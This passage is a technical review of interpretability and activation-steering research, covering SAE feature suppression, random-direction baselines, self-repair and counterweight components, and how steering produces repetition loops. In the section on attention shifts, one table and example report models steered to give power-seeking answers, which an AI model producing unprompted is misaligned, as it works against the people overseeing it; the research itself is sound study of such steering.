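| Random difference | Average difference between randomly paired texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
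| Principal component | Directions along which activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |
| Uniform random | Any direction equally likely | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |

The random differences are the strictest control because they differ from the contrastive directions only in pairing unrelated texts. The exponent for contrastive directions stayed above 2 in five other models, including Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and this result held when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold or the measure of effect. When they gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

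The effect is small, however. For two equally sensitive directions, the formula gives the extra distance that an equal mixture needs, in terms of the sine of the angle:

$$\frac{\sin\alpha}{\sin\alpha_1}=2^{\,1/2-1/p}$$

At $p=2.42$ this is 1.06, so a mixture must go only 6% further than a pure direction. The true difference could be larger, because the candidate directions only approximate the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured exponents of 3 to 3.4 along the true features, and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

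They also discuss other interpretations. Plateaus might reflect a general robustness unrelated to interference, or later layers might map slightly abnormal activations back towards the normal region. Under either interpretation, it would still be true that these models treat some directions specially. But a high exponent doesn't establish that a direction is a feature, because in preliminary work, a search for the highest exponents found directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

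### Random directions as a baseline

The exponent compares a direction with mixtures after scaling away the direction's own sensitivity, so it doesn't show whether a push along an SAE feature has more effect than a random push. Earlier studies tested this directly, and their results depended heavily on how they defined a random push.

Replacing a layer 6 activation in GPT-2 with its SAE reconstruction has nearly the same effect on the model's predictions as moving it the same distance in a random direction, if that direction reflects how real activations vary. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found this by revising a comparison that Wes Gurnee, an interpretability researcher, had made in 2024. Gurnee used uniformly random directions and found that the reconstructions changed predictions much more, which suggested that SAE errors fell in especially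 harmful directions. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so Lee and Heimersheim generated random activations with the same covariance and used the difference between two of them as the direction. Against this baseline, the SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful, though the match was poorer in some layers other than layer 6.

Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in earlier work on plateaus by Heimersheim and Mendel, who had reported that pushes towards another real activation took effect sooner than pushes towards a random one. Both kinds of push moved the original activation $x$ towards a target $t$, so their direction, $t-x$, also subtracted some of the original content. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations as the direction, pushes based on real and random activations had almost the same effect. Heimersheim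 has since noted in the original report that he is less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

The flaw shows that subtracting content already in the activation has a larger effect than adding an equal amount of unrelated content. Suppressing an absent feature removes no such content, so on this evidence it should be one of the milder ways to change the activation.

At layer 6, Lee and Heimersheim added SAE features that were inactive in the text. Every set of features they tried had more effect than uniform random directions of the same length. Some sets had more effect than the covariance-matched baseline, and some had less. Features from SAEs that use fewer features per token had the most effect.

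### Why Llama's features did more harm than random directions

SAE features have no consistent advantage over realistic random directions. Yet suppressing them in Llama made control answers heavily repetitive, while random perturbations of the same size left the text nearly normal. Differences in perturbation size, how its effect was measured, or the baseline could explain why the two findings differ.

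The size of the push is probably not the reason. Lee and Heimersheim tested pushes of up to 101 units, about 1.24 times the average distance between two real activations. The push on Llama was 1.3 to 1.4 times the length of a typical activation. Two orthogonal activations of equal length are 1.41 lengths apart, so the Llama push was roughly as long as the distance between two activations, which is within the range Lee and Heimersheim tested. This comparison would not hold if Llama's activations share a large common component, which would bring them closer together.

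Differences in what the studies measured may explain some of the gap. Lee and Heimersheim averaged the change in next-token probabilities over about two million tokens of existing text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen let the model write whole answers, in which a modest difference at each token can grow. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got the same pattern with three measures, but each also covers only a single step.

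The choice of baseline best explains the difference, because the two findings do not conflict when both use the same baseline. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared features with uniform random directions, and Lee and Heimersheim also found SAE features more harmful than uniform random directions. A push in a uniform random direction lies mostly along directions in which activations vary little, and later layers seem to make little use of these. Repeating the Llama experiment with covariance-matched directions would show how much of the gap is specific to features. If those directions also reduced lexical diversity to about 0.3 of its normal value, the harm would come from pushing along any direction the model commonly uses.

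Two difficulties remain. Lee and Heimersheim added features, whereas Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted them, and adding and subtracting may have different effects. The baseline also can't explain the result for Qwen, where the features did no more general damage than uniform random directions. A poor fit between Qwen's SAE and the chat model might explain it.

### Why one removal can be harmless and several harmful

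The simplest explanation for why suppressing several features does more harm than suppressing one is that the combined change to the activation is larger. On Qwen, suppressing one feature at −500 turned the activation by 32 degrees, and suppressing all three turned it by 50. If the plateau ends between those angles, suppressing one feature is harmless and suppressing all three is not, whatever the features represent. For changes of equal size, the exponents suggest that joint suppression should do slightly less harm than single suppression, unless the features have some further connection. With $p=2.28$, the average for SAE features, a change that mixes three features equally would have to be about 7% larger than a change along one of them to leave the plateau.

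One such connection is a backup, a component that takes over when another fails. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) observed this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer raised the score of the model's preferred token. A later attention layer often raised the score more than before, and some late feed-forward layers that normally lower it lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The team had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so training with missing parts does not explain the response.

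Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the difference between a head's direct contribution to the correct token's score and the drop in that score when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair occurred in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes removing a head even improved the prediction. They attributed possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation and some of the rest to a few neurons that usually counteract the removed head. They doubted that a single mechanism could explain it all.

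Backups can hide the importance of whole groups of components. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give figures for GPT-2-small on sentences in which the model must supply the right one of two names. Three attention heads do much of this work, but removing all three lowers the lead of the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together. For two components, the excess is

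$$I_{12}=\Delta_{12}-\Delta_1-\Delta_2$$

where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the effects of removing each one and $\Delta_{12}$ is the effect of removing both. If either component alone can supply a signal worth 4 points, then $\Delta_1=\Delta_2=0$ and $\Delta_{12}=4$, and the whole effect is interaction.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and ranked the others by how much more their removal mattered than before. This method ranked a known backup above another head in 94% of comparisons, against 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. They then removed other sets of three heads that matched the original three in depth, in the damage their removal caused and in how far it moved the output. After these removals, the rate fell to about 40%, below chance. The response therefore depended on which heads were missing and not simply on how much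 the model had been disturbed.

A similar experiment could test Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's proposal that the three Qwen features can replace one another. Researchers would remove two of the features exactly, then check whether removing the third has a larger effect than it does in the intact model, using matched sets of other features as controls. The test would need text in which all three are active.

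### Ablation as a dose

Removing a component shows its effect at only one setting, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on after the loss from a component that was always counteracting the signal and now has less to counteract. Ahmad and colleagues separated these possibilities by varying the signal gradually.

The study asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each statement was paired with one that differed only in the asserted fact. The verdict margin is the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict.

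Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. With midpoint $m=(a+a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta=a'-a$, setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

At $\lambda=1$ the neuron keeps its normal value. At $\lambda=0$ it sits at the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes true from false. At $\lambda=-1$ it has the partner's value, so the signal is fully reversed.

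Setting a neuron to zero may produce any dose on this scale. Suppose its activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. Zero is then a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is twice a full reversal, and +2 on the false statement, which doubles the signal for "false" instead of removing it. Ahmad and colleagues argue that conventional ablations give each prompt a different dose in this way, which would help explain why self-repair looked so noisy.

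They then measured how other parts of the model responded. For a later neuron or attention direction $r$, they gave it the activation it would have on the partner statement, with the core dosed in both cases, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. This is $E_r$, the contribution of $r$ at that dose. A positive value means that $r$ supports the correct verdict, and a negative one that it opposes it. They found that

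$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is $r$'s contribution when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly $r$ responds to the core. We call $r$ a relay if $\gamma_r$ is positive, because it passes the signal on, and a counterweight if $\gamma_r$ is negative.

A counterweight can look like a backup even though it never switches on. Suppose the core adds $4\lambda$ to the margin and a counterweight adds $-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is 1 normally, 0 when the signal is removed, and −1 when it is reversed. Removing the signal lowers the margin from 3 to 0. The loss is smaller than the core's contribution of 4 because the counterweight's −1 also disappears, although it can look as if a backup had restored one point. If the signal is reversed, the core contributes −4 and the counterweight +1, which now supports the original verdict.

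### How well the law fits

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 responded reliably to the dose. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The ratio of counterweights to relays may differ among other components, because Ahmad and colleagues picked candidates whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake". A direction counted as responding if its slope was reliably different from zero, even if the line fitted poorly. For a few of the 68, the line explained less than a tenth of the variation.

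The fit was usually much better than that. They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65–91% of the variation in these new measurements, depending on the model. This supports a smooth, roughly proportional response rather than a sudden switch, though other smooth curves could fit as well. Directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes (rank correlation 0.73), which suggests the response comes from fixed connections in the model.

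In the name-completion task, the law also held for seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach in GPT-2-small, and all seven were counterweights. On this account, at least some of what earlier researchers saw as backup heads taking over was counterweights opposing less.

Normalisation explains little of the response. Many counterweights switched from opposition to support, which normalisation can't cause because it multiplies all contributions by the same positive number. For one prominent counterweight in each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the final normalisation could account for at most 4.5% of the change, and in half the cases it would have produced a change in the wrong direction. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%, because they replaced a head's output with an unrelated one, which tends to shorten the activation. The dosed swap replaces a signal with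 one of the opposite kind, which need not shorten the activation. Neither figure applies to fixed subtraction at −1,000, which lengthened Qwen's activations by more than half.

### A counterweight under removal and reversal

One counterweight in Gemma is a neuron in layer 38 that promotes the word "wrong". On false statements, its fitted line is

$$E(\lambda)=-0.103-0.727\,\lambda$$

In normal operation the line gives −0.83, so the neuron works against the correct verdict. Removing the core's signal raises this value to −0.10, and reversing the signal raises it to +0.62, at which point the neuron supports the correct verdict. The table compares the line with the measured averages, including at doses far beyond a full reversal.

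| Dose $\lambda$ | State of the core's signal | Contribution from the line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | −0.83 | −0.72 |
| −1 | Reversed | +0.62 | +0.61 |
| −3 | Far past reversal | +2.08 | +2.20 |
| −5 | Further still | +3.53 | +2.59 |
| −7 | Strongest dose tested | +4.99 | +2.73 |

The line still fits surprisingly well at −3 but fails beyond that, because the neuron's response levels off. Most of the 68 directions deviated from their lines sooner, and only ten still followed them past a full reversal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore certify the law only between −1 and 1, the range of values the core takes naturally.

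They also compared dosing one core neuron with dosing two. In Gemma, fully reversing both moved 12 opposing directions by 0.43 on average, slightly less than the sum of the separate effects (0.34 and 0.13). In Mistral, the joint effect was larger than the sum at the lower doses. At a dose of −3 in Gemma, dosing both neurons moved ten of the 12 directions across zero, from opposing the verdict to supporting it, compared with three when either neuron was dosed alone. Several interventions can therefore produce a qualitative change that none of them produces alone, simply because their effects accumulate.

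### Where the soup recipe falls on the scale

If the philosophy feature's mean difference of 11.87 is the contrast, subtracting 500 units gives a dose of about −83 in a philosophical answer and about +85 in a recipe. Because the recipe already lacks the feature, the subtraction exaggerates that absence rather than reversing the recipe's signal.

If the contrast is instead a strength of 120 at the few tokens where the feature fires, the dose in a recipe is about +9. Even that is far outside the certified range, and on the opposite side from the large doses that Ahmad and colleagues tested. They also measured a verdict at a single token, not the quality of longer text. Their slopes therefore can't predict how much the subtraction damages a recipe.

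The levelling-off may matter more at such large doses. A component that has reached its limit gives almost the same output whether the subtraction is 500 units or 600, and may stop responding to the much smaller differences between tokens. If many components reached their limits together, later layers would receive a strong, nearly constant signal at every position and less information about what the recipe had already covered.

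## How a damaged state turns into a repetition loop

Most measurements of how later layers respond cover the choice of a single token. A soup recipe runs to a few hundred tokens, and the model processes the text it has already written before choosing each one. A disturbance that barely affects one token can therefore ruin the answer by the end.

### From one bad token to the next

Suppose someone subtracts a feature at layer 20 of Qwen's 28 layers while the model writes a recipe. The eight layers above receive the altered activation and produce slightly different probabilities for the next token. The chance of an out-of-place word might rise from 0.1% to 1%. Over an answer of 256 tokens, the probability of at least one such word would then rise from 23% to

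$$1-0.99^{256}\approx 92\%$$

Once the model has written a bad word, that word is part of the context for everything that follows. Attention also carries the alteration forward. At each position, an attention head computes a query, compares it with the key of every earlier token, and copies in a mix of those tokens' values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. The model computes each token's keys and values once and stores them in the key-value cache. Above layer 20, it computes them from altered activations, so the alteration stays in the cache for the rest of the answer. The subtraction then alters the activations again at the next position.

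Damage from steering at one layer can accumulate only through the text and through the keys and values stored above that layer. It does not accumulate in the residual stream, because each position loses 500 units only once. The layers up to the 20th process any given text exactly as they would without steering.

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) give a small example of damage that depends on how long the steering lasts. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat the sentence "It is snowing" and steered it towards the past tense. The model wrote "It was snowing" when they steered only at the token before the verb, but when they steered the final token at each step, it began "It was a day" and left out the snow. They tested such variations on only three examples per task.

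Damaged text also makes further damage more likely. Wei and colleagues took ten-passage stretches from their self-continuing Conrad pastiche and had the model write the next passage. A judge rated 82% of the continuations clean when all ten passages were clean, and 28% when all ten were degenerate. These stretches came from natural runs, so some may have been harder to continue for other reasons, but the gap is large.

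### Why repetition reinforces itself

Repetition is an especially stable kind of damage. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, fed a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence up to 100 times and tracked the probability of each token. After a single repetition, the probability had risen for more than 90% of tokens, even in sentences made of random words. It then climbed almost steadily to a ceiling. This self-reinforcement effect was stronger for sentences with a higher initial probability, and the text a model generates tends to be text to which it assigns a high probability.

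The effect also occurs in larger models. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that repeating a sentence ten times sharply raised its probability in every model tested, and that one repeated token is enough to start the process.

The effect turns a slight tendency to repeat into a loop. Suppose the model has written a four-token phrase once, and the chance of repeating each token depends on how many copies of the phrase are already in the text. The chance of repeating the whole phrase is then the fourth power of the chance per token.

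| Copies already written | Chance per token | Chance of another copy | Phrases that get it, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 6% | 63 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 24% | 15 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 52% | 8 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 85% | 7 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 96% | 6 |

Nearly all phrases stop repeating at the first two steps, and those that get past them rarely stop soon after. If suppression weakened the alternatives so that the chance per token started at 0.70 and every later value also moved up one row, about 102 phrases in 1,000 would reach five copies, up from 7 in 1,000. A disturbance equivalent to one extra repetition would make lasting loops about 15 times as common.

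Evidence from unsteered models supports the idea that the first few tokens determine whether a loop develops. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) located the point where a loop began, replaced its first two tokens with other likely candidates, and let the model continue. The share of degenerate outputs fell from 5.9% to 0.7% under random sampling, and from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding, where the model always chooses the most likely token.

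### The components that copy

Induction heads do much of the copying. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If "high-pressure" was followed by "and" earlier in an explanation, an induction head makes "and" more likely the next time "high-pressure" occurs. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) shows that the heads most important for copying in Llama-2-7B attended to an item that was about to recur, but not in control sentences.

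Some neurons in the feed-forward blocks also respond to repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compares their positions with those of induction heads. The two peaked in the same layers in Gemma-2B but showed no strong alignment in Pythia-2.8B or Llama-3.2-3B, so they don't seem to form one fixed unit. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing both kinds of component made models worse at recognising sequences that contain a pattern.

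This copying mechanism is useful in ordinary text, which has to repeat names, quantities and terms. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) finds little looping in several instruction-tuned models without steering, although looping has returned in models trained to reason at length. Suppression can therefore cause a loop just by weakening whatever normally outweighs copying.

The cache can then hold a loop in place. Many recent models, including the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, encode position by rotating queries and keys, so that an attention score depends on the distance between two tokens and not on where they stand in the text. If the text repeats every $P$ tokens and the internal states roughly repeat with it, the query at position $t$ compares with the key at position $i$ just as it did one cycle earlier:

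$$s_{t,i}\approx s_{t-P,\,i-P}$$

The heads then pass on nearly the same information in each cycle, and the model produces nearly the same probabilities. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives this relation and tests a remedy based on it, a monitor that detects the start of a loop and deletes the repeated stretch from the cache. On prompts designed to cause loops, this reduced the frequency of loops by more than 90 percentage points. Since deleting the stored copies usually ended the loop without changing the model's weights, the copies must have been helping to sustain it. However, the models were unsteered, and a model under fixed subtraction would keep receiving the original disturbance after the deletion.

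### The features in the "Repeat Curse" study

If some SAE features promote repetition, suppressing an unrelated feature might activate them and cause loops. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, looked for such features in GPT-2-small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

They first located the layers that contribute most to repetition. They gave the models eight prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer favoured another "Jack" over an alternative such as "Jackson". In the two highest-scoring layers of each model, they then amplified the SAE features one at a time, with a steering coefficient of 2, and had the model answer questions. They gave the answers a repeat score from 0 to 1, based on how often words recur. If the answers scored at least 0.4, a threshold chosen with the help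 of human ratings, they called the feature a repetition feature.

The table gives scores for questions that ask for lists, with all the repetition features in a layer changed together. The control column shows the effect of amplifying the same number of other features, chosen at random.

| Model and layer | No change | Other features raised | Repetition features raised | Repetition features lowered |
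|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small, 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

Part of the increase follows from how Yao and colleagues selected the features, since they chose ones that produced high scores when amplified. Lowering the features' activations is a more independent test, and it reduced repetition on list questions in most settings. It made almost no difference on ordinary factual questions, which produced little repetition to begin with.

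These features may not represent repetition itself. Those found on several sets of questions were mostly associated with names, times and mathematics. Since the score counts recurring words, a feature that makes a model mention the same name in every sentence would also be counted as a repetition feature.

Suppressing unrelated features may activate repetition features, but this is an inference. Yao and colleagues did not test it, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not track repetition features in Qwen. One plausible route is that the subtraction directly raises any repetition feature that has a negative cosine with the suppressed direction. Alternatively, suppression might cause the first repeated phrase in some other way, and the repeated text might then activate the features. Timing would distinguish these routes, since only the first would raise the features before any phrase recurs.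 *A Coin Flip Per Token* suggests that repetition could also arise without these features, because steering lowers the probability of the most likely continuations and the model produces repeated sequences instead.

### Attention that shifts to the wrong tokens

To continue a recipe sensibly, a model has to draw on the request and on the steps it has already written. Steering can interfere with this. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied a form of steering that adds a vector $r$ to the queries of the attention heads, with strength $\lambda$. If $k_j$ and $k_m$ are the keys of two earlier tokens and $n$ is the number of dimensions in a head, the gap between the two tokens' attention scores changes by

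$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{n}}\;r\cdot(k_j-k_m)$$

A change that is the same for every token cancels out, so only differences between keys matter. In ordinary use, fewer than 30 tokens out of about 250 received 80% of a head's attention. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. Steering often moved attention from the focus tokens to the tail, and did so more as $\lambda$ grew.

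Removing every part of the vector that affects differences between keys would prevent this, but it also removed most of the steering effect. Luo and colleagues therefore removed only the part that shifts attention between focus and tail tokens. They estimated the relevant directions from sample tasks and projected them out of the vector in the 20% of heads most at risk. They call this steering via key-orthogonal projections, or SKOP. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. The first two rows are judge scores from 1 to 4, and the others are percentages.

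| Measure | No steering | Query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Truthfulness | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Science questions | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Common sense | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept almost all of the steering effect on the first three measures and recovered most of the lost performance on the other four. This is good evidence for the attention explanation, because the correction targets one specific cause. Projection left most of the vector's length intact, so the improvement doesn't simply come from weaker steering. When the researchers tested the two parts of the vector separately, the part SKOP keeps produced most of the steering and the part it removes caused most of the harm. Turning steering off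 entirely in the at-risk heads worked less well.

When ordinary query steering shifts a model's attention, the model can miss facts in its prompt. Given a word problem that stated the price of a pizza, the steered model replied that the price was missing. With SKOP, it solved the problem and still added the power-seeking content. Query steering also did more harm on longer texts. In a test of finding a detail in a 16,000-token document, accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with query steering and 88.2% with SKOP.

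It is uncertain how far this applies to the soup recipe. Luo and colleagues amplified behaviours instead of suppressing features, and measured accuracy instead of repetition. Subtracting a vector from the residual stream also changes keys, values and the feed-forward blocks, a case they leave to future work. Their algebra covers part of this case. If every position loses the same vector, every key in the next attention layer shifts by the same amount. This changes all scores for a given query equally and cancels out, so only the query shift affects the attention weights, as in their analysis. This argument ignores normalisation and position encoding, and it holds only for the first layer above the intervention.

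### Sampling and penalties

*Penalty Decoding* (2023) finds that repetition strongly reinforces itself under greedy decoding and that random sampling reduces this effect. But when Klerings and colleagues compared greedy decoding with nucleus sampling under steering, sampling did not consistently reduce the share of degenerate outputs. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, chooses at random from only the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold. Their definition of degenerate output included sentences without a verb, which random sampling would not be expected to repair.

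Nucleus sampling can lock a loop, making it impossible to leave. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, prove that if the next token of a loop has a probability at or above the threshold, it is the only candidate left. In the four-token example, a threshold of 0.95 makes another copy certain once four copies exist. Without the threshold, and with a probability of 0.99 per token, the loop would last about 24 more copies on average and then end. In eleven unsteered models, 71–100% of the repeated texts they tested were locked at a threshold of 0.9, and none were locked under unrestricted sampling.

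Lowering the temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely, can make locking easier. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before a threshold of 0.9, a probability of 0.823 is enough to lock. Repetition penalties help only if they are large enough. Taking a fixed 2 points off the loop token's score raises the probability needed to lock from 0.9 to 0.985, but many loops exceed that after enough copies. A penalty that grows with each repetition eventually breaks the loop. Adding such a penalty to a widely used sampler cut the number of loops that ran to the length limit from 150 to 0 in 1,800 generations.

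These remedies reduce repetition but don't correct the altered activation. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, found that random sampling reduced repetition but increased hallucination, so a steered answer that no longer loops may instead contain errors that are harder to notice.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Feedback through the text can also help a model recover. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while amplifying an unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. When steered towards body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began its explanation of probability with standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better answer, though with a stray reference to optics.

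Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and gave a better answer than its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved in fewer than 1% of cases. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it may miss cases where models recovered silently.

To find out what triggers a restart, McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered model continue the beginning of a steered answer. It corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes restarts both less frequent and less likely to succeed.

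Another experiment measured how much earlier good text improves continuations while steering continues. Continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic context accounts for roughly half of the improvement, and the cause of the rest is unknown. Recovery was most common at intermediate steering strengths, and stronger steering ended in repetition even with a repetition penalty.

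Wei and colleagues tried to help the model recover by intervening from outside. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input, to detect degenerate passages. When a probe flagged a passage, they had the model write a new one. After contaminated context, this raised the share of clean continuations by 15 percentage points. Steering the model away from degeneration only when the probe flagged a passage worked about as well, but steering it constantly had no detectable effect.

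They then added the probe to their method of choosing among several steered candidates. Rejecting the candidates it flagged cut degenerate passages by a factor of two to three, and the benefit lasted through runs of 8,464 steps. Some of that reduction comes from selection alone, since discarding bad passages lowers their number even if context has no effect. The passages also matched the intended mood less closely, with the correlation falling from 0.96 to 0.79.

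### Why some answers loop and others fill with placeholders

Under the same joint suppression, Qwen wrote invented placeholder codes in its soup recipes and repeated phrases in its engine explanations, so the prompt must influence the kind of failure. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen point out that nearly all the placeholders came from the recipe and the tyre instructions, the two prompts with the most rigid format.

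A likely explanation is that a recipe's layout is easier to predict than its content. Headings, quantities and numbered steps follow a familiar pattern, so the model may still produce them when it has lost the information needed to fill them in. An engine explanation has no such layout, so when the model lacks the information it needs, the most likely continuation may be a phrase already in the text.

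Format can't be the whole explanation. Chen and Wang found that unsteered models looped more often with structured prompts than with prose (21% against 0% in Qwen3-4B, and 16% against 7% in Llama-3.1-8B), so a rigid layout doesn't protect against loops. The suppressed direction also matters, since the five unrelated triples damaged answers to the same prompts without producing placeholders.

Whether a model starts looping may also depend on how badly it is damaged. Ivgi and colleagues found that as a model becomes more uncertain during an answer, it moves from hallucination to degenerate text and finally to repetition. Placeholder text could be the middle stage. Doubling the joint suppression on Qwen produced more loops and truncated answers, which fits this order. However, lexical diversity returned almost to normal, which does not fit.

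The two failures look different, but copying may contribute to both. In one recipe, the code "Vc. 100+" appears after the difficulty level and again after the main ingredient. Once the model had written the code, copying would make it more likely in the next empty slot, just as copying makes "high-pressure" more likely in the engine text. Invented codes should reinforce themselves more slowly than ordinary phrases if they start out less likely, and the recipe's headings keep interrupting them. This could explain why the recipe keeps its layout instead of collapsing into a single repeated code.
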